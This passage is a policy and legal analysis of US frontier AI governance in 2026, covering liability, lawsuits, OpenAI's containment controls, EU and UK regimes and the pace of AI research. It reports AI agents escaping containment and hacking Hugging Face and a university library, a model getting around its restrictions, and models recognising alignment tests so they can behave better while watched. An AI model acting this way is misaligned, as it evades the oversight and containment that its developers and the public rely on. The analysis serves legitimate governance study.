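Federal policy gave OpenAI little encouragement to pause. In the same week, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". OpenAI was already in its second pause. The day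 before the signing, it had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to document the safety of each frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

Fear of future laws may have contributed, since members of Congress were demanding action. But OpenAI was also asking for laws. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it urged governments to require better security from developers and to change the incentives that drive the pace of development, and it promised to work on voluntary standards "with or without government support". The race models would predict this from a company that wants to slow down without falling behind competitors, though a company may also ask for rules because it expects to help write them.

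### The controls that followed

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It keeps frontier training off the internet and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of the isolated environment.

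A central "Control Room" can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, much faster than in September, but someone still has to decide to give the order. The Control Room works on the systems that run the model, so it can stop the output even if a researcher didn't write a stop function. Frontier research models also stop if the Control Room fails.

Internal deployment may be the riskiest transition in a model's development, because staff can then connect the model to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI tests the model's behaviour before this transition and monitors all use of its frontier models afterwards. No federal law requires these steps, so other developers could adopt weaker ones and OpenAI could abandon its own.

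Outsiders also have difficulty judging when a pause should end. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how OpenAI earlier withdrew a model from internal use after it got around its restrictions, then restored access weeks later. The post's search of the research literature found almost no measurable standards for resuming. In September OpenAI did set conditions, promising to confirm the repair and run more attack tests, but it alone decided when it had met them.

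### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the newer federal standards for encryption that can resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

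Officials influenced the announcement. The companies consulted them on what to disclose and when, and the White House promoted the result. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, connected the companies' conduct to the September accord. The accord may have made cooperation easier. But security researchers were telling defenders about flaws before telling the public well before the accord existed, and no federal statute specifically required the companies to report these findings.

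Anthropic's handling of similar discoveries is a better clue. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November, the company announced a theoretical attack on the newer encryption standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. Five days later, it withheld the details of weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on now.

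Federal policy hardly changed in those five days, so the best explanation for the difference is how dangerous each finding was. The government may also have asked for more secrecy about the more serious weaknesses, and outsiders cannot separate the government's advice from the companies' own judgment. Anthropic was cooperating with the NSA, part of the Defense Department, while fighting that department in court. Officials' goodwill was valuable to Anthropic, but the company would have had good reasons to report the flaws anyway.

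### Staff who left

According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

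David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports. Its pauses support the claim that it slows down, but they also support some of Robinson's criticism, because they came after its models had escaped and its monitoring had not covered all the runs that used tools.

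Staff made similar complaints when Biden was President. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The resignations are evidence of disagreements inside the companies, but they don't show that Trump's policies caused those disagreements.

### What the record can show about cause

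Federal policy most clearly affected releases when officials dealt directly with a company. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, and OpenAI changed its launch of GPT-5.6 after a request from the White House. In both cases the demand is documented, and the company quickly changed its plans. There is much weaker evidence that general policies, such as revoking Biden's order or praising self-regulation, affected what developers released.

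Even a perfect match between federal policy and developers' behaviour would be only moderately good evidence that one caused the other, partly because there are so few companies. If five developers each independently had an even chance of weakening their promises for reasons unrelated to federal policy, all five would do so one time in 32. Developers also copy and compete with each other, so a shared retreat unrelated to policy could happen much more often than that.

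The effect of federal policy is also hard to separate from that of Chinese competition. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model whose abilities surprised American competitors. If a developer became less careful that spring, either deregulation or competition could explain it.

There is no good comparison group either. The leading American developers work under the same federal government, and most sell the same models nationwide, so state laws don't create a separate group of unregulated companies. Chinese developers face different laws, markets and chip supplies. Outsiders also learn mainly about the restraint that companies announce, so they may never find out that a developer quietly cancelled a dangerous model or skipped a test.

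Internal documents could help show what developers would do without legal pressure, especially drafts of plans made before a government acted. Congress might also accidentally create a useful test if state duties lapsed before federal ones took effect. EU law would still give some developers a reason to publish frameworks during that gap, but any promises they kept beyond its requirements would be better evidence of their own judgment than anything they have published under threat of a fine.

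## Who answers for a harmful deployment?

Fines under the state frontier laws go to the state, so anyone a model harms has to sue for compensation. Most of these claims rest on negligence or product liability, which judges developed for accidents involving things like machines, cars and drugs. These rules work fairly well when a chatbot injures its own user, but badly when a criminal uses a model to harm thousands of strangers.

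### Negligence and defective products

In a negligence case, the victim must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused the injury. Judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented, a test Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Suppose a $2 million filter would have lowered the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 10,000. The filter would have prevented $10 million in expected harm, so leaving it out would be negligent under Hand's test. The test counts harm to everyone, including harm the developer doesn't expect to pay for.

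A victim can win a product liability case by showing that a product's design was defective, sometimes without proving that the maker was careless. Victims often do this by pointing to a safer design that the maker could have used. Someone harmed by an attack carried out with Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 could cite Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic would answer that defenders need the abilities those safeguards block.

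Courts have not settled whether a model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself sued the maker of a chatbot he had grown attached to. A federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Developers might invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, but that defence is doubtful when the company's own model wrote the text.

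### When a criminal uses the model

Suppose a gang uses a frontier model to write software that shuts down 40 hospitals. To hold the developer liable, the hospitals must show that the gang used that developer's model. The evidence is probably in the developer's logs, but if the developer published the weights, there is probably no evidence.

Victims must also show that the attack would have failed without the model. Courts normally ask whether this is more likely than not. If 10 of every 100 attempted attacks would succeed without the model and 15 succeed with it, the model accounts for a third of the successful attacks. Each victim can then show only a 33% chance that the model made the difference, so none recovers anything. If 25 succeeded with the model, each victim could show a 60% chance and recover in full.

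The developer will also blame the gang. A deliberate crime by someone else can break the chain of causation, but usually not if the defendant's conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime. A company that tests its models for hacking ability can hardly claim that hacking was unforeseeable. But courts are reluctant to hold companies liable for what strangers do. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that, under a federal anti-terrorism law, social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to keep Islamic State off their services.

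Some losses fall outside negligence law. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses sue in negligence for lost income alone. Much of the damage from a large cyberattack would be the same kind of loss. Even a victim who won might not collect in full. Anthropic told investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

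Claims are simpler when a model does harm without a criminal directing it. OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so Hugging Face would not have to trace an outside user. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has also barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

### Where the cases stand

By early December 2026, no court was known to have ordered a frontier developer to pay for a death. The largest group of claims is in San Francisco, where a state court is handling many suits against OpenAI together. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts a dozen earlier complaints from one legal group, Tech Justice Law, and four more filed on 14 October. One of the new cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED (*Families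 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that ChatGPT had made his son believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. OpenAI can still dispute causation in such cases, but the user is also the victim, and a record of the conversations may survive.

A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raises the harder problem of harm to third parties. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

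State attorneys general can avoid part of this problem by suing over what OpenAI told the public, because a state can often prove deception without proving that the product caused a particular death. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued in June under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and eight more states filed coordinated suits in October. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. The October suits also cite agents that break into computers, and Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests them.

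The states are seeking court orders as well as money. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked its judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. The other eight states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

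### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge halt unlawful or unfair business practices but not award damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

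- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The non-profits also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of the community. Under this theory, they don't have to wait for a catastrophe and then trace it to one company. Their evidence includes an AI agent's attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, as well as executives' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

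The plaintiffs must first show they have a right to sue. Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to show a loss of money or property. California's Supreme Court made that easier for campaign groups in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), holding that staff time diverted to fighting a practice can count as a loss.

It will be harder to identify a law the companies have broken. No statute forbids building superintelligence, so much of the case depends on nuisance law. A California appeals court used nuisance law in 2017 to make former paint manufacturers pay for removing lead from old homes. The lead in that case was already on the walls, which is much stronger evidence than an executive's guess about the future, even a sincere one.

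The companies will also argue that the decision belongs to legislators, who chose disclosure over a freeze when they passed SB 53. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's Supreme Court held that judges can't use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid what legislators have permitted. The opinion also helps the non-profits, because it distinguishes permitting something from failing to ban it. Still, a single state judge would be halting an industry nationwide, and judges can decline cases that would require them to set complex economic policy.

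A freeze is therefore unlikely. The hacking claims have a better chance because the intrusions have already happened and hacking is illegal, although intent may be hard to prove. A judge could order better containment during testing without deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence.

### Does government review shift responsibility?

If a developer were sued over a model that federal officials had reviewed, it would probably tell the jury about the review. In most injury cases, complying with a safety rule is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. Following industry practice is not always enough either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. The court held the tugs' owner responsible even though most tugs did not carry reliable radios.

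Federal approval can block a lawsuit altogether, as it has for some medical devices. Congress barred states from adding to certain federal requirements for devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied that bar to devices that had passed full approval, in which regulators spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. It had refused to do so in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) for a device cleared through a shorter review, in which regulators spent an average of 20 hours and mainly checked whether the device resembled an older one. Prescription drugs also go through a long review, but Congress wrote no similar bar for them. Without one, the Court allowed a patient to sue over a drug's approved label in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), because the manufacturer had been free to strengthen the warning.

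A clearance under the secret AI framework would be a weaker defence than any of these approvals. No statute gives it legal effect, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, so a developer could hardly argue that officials had approved its model. The developer would also struggle to prove what officials had checked, since both the framework and the test are secret. A good result on a hacking benchmark would be irrelevant if the model helped someone make a pathogen.

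The review could even hurt the developer. If officials pointed out a weakness and the developer released the model anyway, a victim could use the warning to show that the developer knew of the danger.

Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. That defence would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model that the developer designed for the public.

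Victims would be unlikely to succeed if they sued the government instead. Federal law shields officials' policy judgments from injury claims, and deciding how to run a voluntary review is probably such a judgment. So officials may learn of a danger through the review without the government being liable if they misjudge it.

### Proposed shields and duties

Congress could make clearance a defence, or make developers easier to sue. It has been asked to do both:

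- **The RISE Act.** Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025 to protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information about the model.
- **The AI LEAD Act.** Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025 to treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs and missing warnings.
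- **The White House framework.** In March 2026, the administration asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models.

The White House proposal would protect developers in the cases where victims already have the most trouble recovering damages. A liability shield that depends on disclosure is easier to defend because the public gets information in return, but it can also weaken developers' incentive to fix the dangers they disclose.

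Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has named transparency and liability as the two main ways governments can change the AI race, according to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*.

### Would a rival have released it anyway?

Developers can also defend a release morally by arguing that holding a model back achieves little if a competitor will soon release one just as dangerous. Suppose a model would cause $120 million in expected harm a year, and a rival will release an equally harmful one in a month. Releasing first adds only about $10 million in expected harm. If the first company has better safeguards and takes customers from the rival, its release might reduce the total harm.

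The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and work faster. Williams thought that comparing outcomes alone missed that George is responsible for what he does himself in a way he isn't for what the other chemist does. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter can answer that keeping George's conscience clean doesn't help the people the weapons kill.

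But the argument also depends on a prediction about rivals, which a company can easily get wrong and has a financial reason to get wrong. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, and OpenAI did not report a model at its own Critical cyber threshold until September. The two companies measure danger differently, but defenders had at least some time to repair their software before attackers had such a model. The prediction can also be self-fulfilling, since each company's preparations give the others a reason to hurry.

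Several companies can cause a harm together even if each correctly argues that the others would have caused it anyway. Minnesota's Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920). It allowed a railway to be held liable for a fire that merged with another and burned the plaintiff's property, even if the other fire would have destroyed it anyway. Otherwise, two careless people could each escape liability by blaming the other.

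Bengio (2026) wrote in an open letter to AI researchers on 8 October that each American company believes it must develop the technology first because only it will use it morally. He rejected that argument, writing that none of them is prepared to build the technology safely. If he is right, being more careful than a rival is not enough. Sam Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that "we have a choice in front of us", and Bengio replied that the heads of the large laboratories do not act as if they believe it.

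Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave these companies, though he conceded that they have access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He has an interest in their leaving, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that develops AI and wants to recruit them. His advice also faces George's problem, that less careful engineers may replace the careful ones who leave. Bengio's best reply is that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough to justify staying.

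A company that withholds what it knows about a model's risks can't fairly treat Congress's silence as consent to release it. Congress has passed no law either way, and developers know far more about unreleased models than legislators do. A developer might respond that the law permits the release and that elected officials should decide how much risk society accepts. This would be persuasive if Congress had studied the risks and chosen to allow them.

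A developer's argument that its rivals won't slow down is a better reason for common rules than an excuse for a harmful deployment. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share filing to mean that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. But an agreement between companies to slow down carries legal risk. AI users have already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A federal statute could require or authorise a joint slowdown and remove that risk.

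### Who answers inside the company

Victims usually sue the company, because executives are personally liable only for wrongs they took part in. Directors answer mainly to shareholders. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker whose products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. But any money from such a suit normally goes to the company rather than the victims.

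Anthropic's structure makes it harder still for outsiders to hold its leaders to account. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned stock market listing, divides control as follows:

| Who | Economic stake from these shares | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| Seven co-founders (Class F) | None | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors |
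| Public shareholders (Class A) | Yes | At most 49.9% of those votes |
| Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | Yes | No votes, except where the law requires them |
| Employees (Class E) | None | Votes on certain limited matters |

The founders also own Class A shares. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they can do so without losing the controlling vote, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The controlling share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

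Public shareholders therefore can't remove a chief executive who takes too many risks. They also can't punish one who delays a profitable model for safety, which is the best argument for the arrangement. Trustees with no financial interest in the company choose a majority of its directors, so they are best placed to insist on caution.

It isn't clear that the trust would do so. Four of its five seats are filled, by the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

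Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, not the people affected. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

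## Do the present rules match the risks?

Lawsuits come after the harm, so protection against the worst outcomes depends on rules that take effect beforehand. Federal and state measures together protect fairly well against hacking, less well against biological weapons, and poorly against models that escape their developers' control.

### Six tests of adequacy

A set of rules can fail in several ways, and fixing one failure may not fix another. Six tests cover most of them:

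- Coverage: a rule has to apply to the danger before anyone is hurt.
- Information: developers know most about their models, so officials can rarely act on a danger unless developers report it.
- Legal power: officials who know about a danger need lawful authority to order a fix or stop the model.
- Technical capacity: someone in government must be able to judge whether a developer's account is right.
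- Speed: an attack can spread within hours, and nobody can recall published weights.
- Fair procedure: clear criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal tell a company what it must do, and make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike.

Some supporters of strict rules also care about procedure. In *Check Before Launch*, the centre-left think tank Third Way argues for compulsory vetting of frontier models, but wants any decision to block a release to be time-limited and as reversible as possible. It also wants safety evaluations to be as transparent as practicable.

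The table applies the tests to five areas of risk, counting federal and state rules together. "Strong" means that existing measures do most of what the test requires. "Partial" means that they depend on voluntary cooperation, disputed authority or narrow definitions. "Weak" means that there is little to rely on. These ratings are judgments, and a reasonable person could move several of them up or down one level.

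| Risk | Coverage | Information | Legal power | Capacity | Speed | Fair procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber misuse** | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| **Biological misuse** | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| **Loss of control** | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| **Internal deployment** | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
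| **Open-weight models** | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak | Strong |

The present rules address cyber misuse better than other risks because the federal review concentrates on it and the NSA has deep expertise in hacking. The Commerce Department also showed in June that it could get a model taken offline within hours, though its legal grounds were doubtful and it published no criteria.

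State laws require large developers to address biological misuse in their safety frameworks, and CAISI tests some models by agreement. But the state laws cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's order set a lower threshold for specialised biological models, and no current American rule on frontier models replaces it. LawAI says a national testing institute should examine other models alongside general-purpose ones, such as genome models that could help design new pathogens.

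The main problem with open-weight models is timing, because the federal framework does not cover them before release and no official can withdraw them afterwards. State laws cover a large American developer that publishes its weights, but they would be hard to enforce against a company in China.

Procedure is fairest where officials have the least power. California has to persuade a judge before it can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, while Commerce could stop foreigners from using Fable 5 by sending a letter. Giving officials more power over escaped models would therefore address that risk better but might make the procedure less fair, unless Congress wrote the procedure at the same time.

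### The escapes of 2026

The low ratings for loss of control come largely from events in the summer of 2026. LawAI reports that within a few weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. The British institute is a government body that specialises in testing models, and its failure shows that expertise doesn't guarantee safe testing. A larger CAISI would also need strong containment.

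None of these incidents is known to have triggered a mandatory report under US frontier AI law. California decided that the attack on Hugging Face fell below its threshold, and the public learned of the other cases because the organisations chose to disclose them.

A broader definition of a critical safety incident would have been of limited help. OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for four days. Even if the attack had counted as such an incident and the company had noticed it at once, California's 15-day deadline would have allowed the report to arrive 11 days after the attack ended. New York's 72-hour deadline, which applies from January, would require a report by the third day of such an attack, but New York's office could not then order the company to stop the model.

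Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on US policy, called voluntary reports "insufficient" at an event in August. Arnold asked for mandatory incident reports backed by a power to investigate, more visibility into internal deployment, and government response plans written before the next serious incident. The first two would improve information, and the third would address speed and legal power, where present rules are weakest.

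Testing is also getting harder. A November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* says researchers had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of ability. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looks fake or a task looks like a trap. A model that recognises a test of its behaviour might behave better during it than in real use, which would make good results less reassuring, whoever ran the test.

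Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, which affects private auditors as much as officials. Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act are relying on audits to make up for the government's lack of staff. Audits can still establish whether a company followed its own procedures, since that doesn't require a perfect test of the model, but they are a weaker check on whether the model is safe.

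### AI's share of AI research

Internal deployment matters more as developers use AI to build new models. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, each generation of models does most of the work of producing a better one. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote in its proposal for a federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, that it already saw "early signs" of this in current systems.

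It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. METR (2026) also cites self-reported gains of about four times at Anthropic and about two times in its own research, but notes that both figures came with warnings to treat them with great caution. People can misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

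On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample from its own codebase.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), covers 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

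These figures are logarithms of perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next piece of text. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after.

The data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster this year, but weak evidence that AI research assistants caused the improvement. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the company's March model in similar terms.

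In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores although almost three years separated them. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, which this measure does not capture. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen data is small.

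The next year should help to distinguish between these explanations. A company that is catching up will run out of old ideas to apply, so its progress should slow. If AI is speeding up the research, the fast decline could continue or steepen. Figures from other developers would also help, because they probably did not all have the same two-year delay.

At the new rate, loss falls as much in three months as it used to in 21, so it would fall as much in the year between two Illinois audits as it used to in seven years. Loss isn't the same as danger, but whichever explanation is right, a schedule that suited the old pace could leave officials working from badly outdated information.

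No American law specifically requires developers to tell the government how much of their research AI is doing. A developer might mention it in California's confidential summaries of risks from internal use if it considers the automation a catastrophic risk. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring this disclosure directly. Developers would give the federal government confidential quarterly reports, with measures that an auditor could check and an account of how humans oversee the automated research. They would also report any material change within four business days. That deadline matters most if progress is fast, because most of a sudden change could happen between quarterly reports.

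### Limits that outsiders can verify

Officials would learn about fast progress from reports, but the reports would not slow it. Pachocki proposes that developers also adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements. A developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. The limits would apply during development, so they could cover a model that only staff use.

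Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, said he was eager to work on shared measures, and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, such as not accounting for reinforcement learning.

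Comparing companies would also be difficult because, as Mowshowitz points out, scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into pieces. Loss also doesn't measure what a model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A limit on loss would therefore work better alongside tests for particular dangers than in place of them. It may still be a better guide than computation alone, since developers keep getting better performance from the same number of operations.

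In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published on the legal site Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) make a broader proposal. They argue that the development and deployment of frontier AI can both be constrained by limits that people can verify, report on and independently audit. Measured against the six tests, the proposal has clear advantages if verification works. Limits on development would cover internal models, reporting would inform officials, and outside audits would add to the government's capacity.

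Nuclear arms control had the same difficulty. According to War on the Rocks, a national security publication, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year in the 1963 test-ban talks, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could spy. No technical expert could say which number was right, because each government was deciding how much uncertainty it would tolerate. The resulting treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

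A limit on AI training may be harder to check than a ban on explosions, because most of the evidence is inside the developer's data centres. An inspector would need access to valuable secrets, and a company could try to hide a training run or measure its loss on easier text. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the government to work on verification now. It recommends prize competitions led by CAISI, research programmes at two federal science agencies and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what happens in it. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing power without another country's cooperation. Congress could require incident reports long before these methods were ready, but a strict limit on development would be hard to enforce without them.

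### What Europe requires

The European Union has several of the powers that American officials lack. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

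The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The company can respond to the Commission's findings before it is fined and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice afterwards. Europe therefore combines legal power and fair procedure better than Washington does. By early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for four months, so there was little evidence of how well it would use them.

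Europe's rules have some of the same gaps as California's. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act defines a serious incident mainly by its harmful results, so a break-in that causes no physical damage may not count. The Commission has tried to fix this in guidelines that extend the term to "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model or its physical infrastructure, and the EU's code of practice for developers has similar wording. But guidelines can't amend the Act, so a company could dispute this reading in court.

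The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. A model used only by engineers in California may fall outside the Act, although the code calls for developers to manage risks earlier in a model's life. Europe is stricter than the federal framework on open weights. The Act exempts many open-source developers from paperwork, but not those whose models pose systemic risk.

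When American developers comply with European rules, they probably raise some standards at home. A company that tests a model for European regulators usually sells the same model in the United States, so American users benefit from any fixes. Americans can also read the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote partly for those regulators.

European law is a useful source of testing and disclosure for Americans, but a poor substitute for a domestic power to stop a dangerous model. Reports that developers send to the Commission are largely confidential, so American officials may not see them. A company can also delay a product in Europe while selling it elsewhere, as several American technology companies have done. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, though the Act still binds it. And if the Commission ordered a model off the European market, Americans could go on using it.

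### Britain's expert without powers

Britain has put capacity ahead of legal power. Its AI Security Institute can't fine a developer or block a release, but LawAI reports that it has £66 million in annual funding, priority access to computing power and higher salaries than the rest of the civil service. Congress set aside at most $10 million to establish CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

That weakness may help it get information. Industry groups in Germany, which decided in June 2026 to create its own institute, want testers kept clearly separate from regulators. They argue that developers will share more about unreleased models with a scientific partner than with an agency that might use the information against them.

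The American arrangement mixes the two roles, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Anthropic. A developer might reasonably hesitate to show CAISI its next model's weaknesses. Compulsory reporting would reduce this problem, because developers could no longer choose whether to share. If testing stays voluntary, Congress could instead restrict how Commerce uses what CAISI learns.

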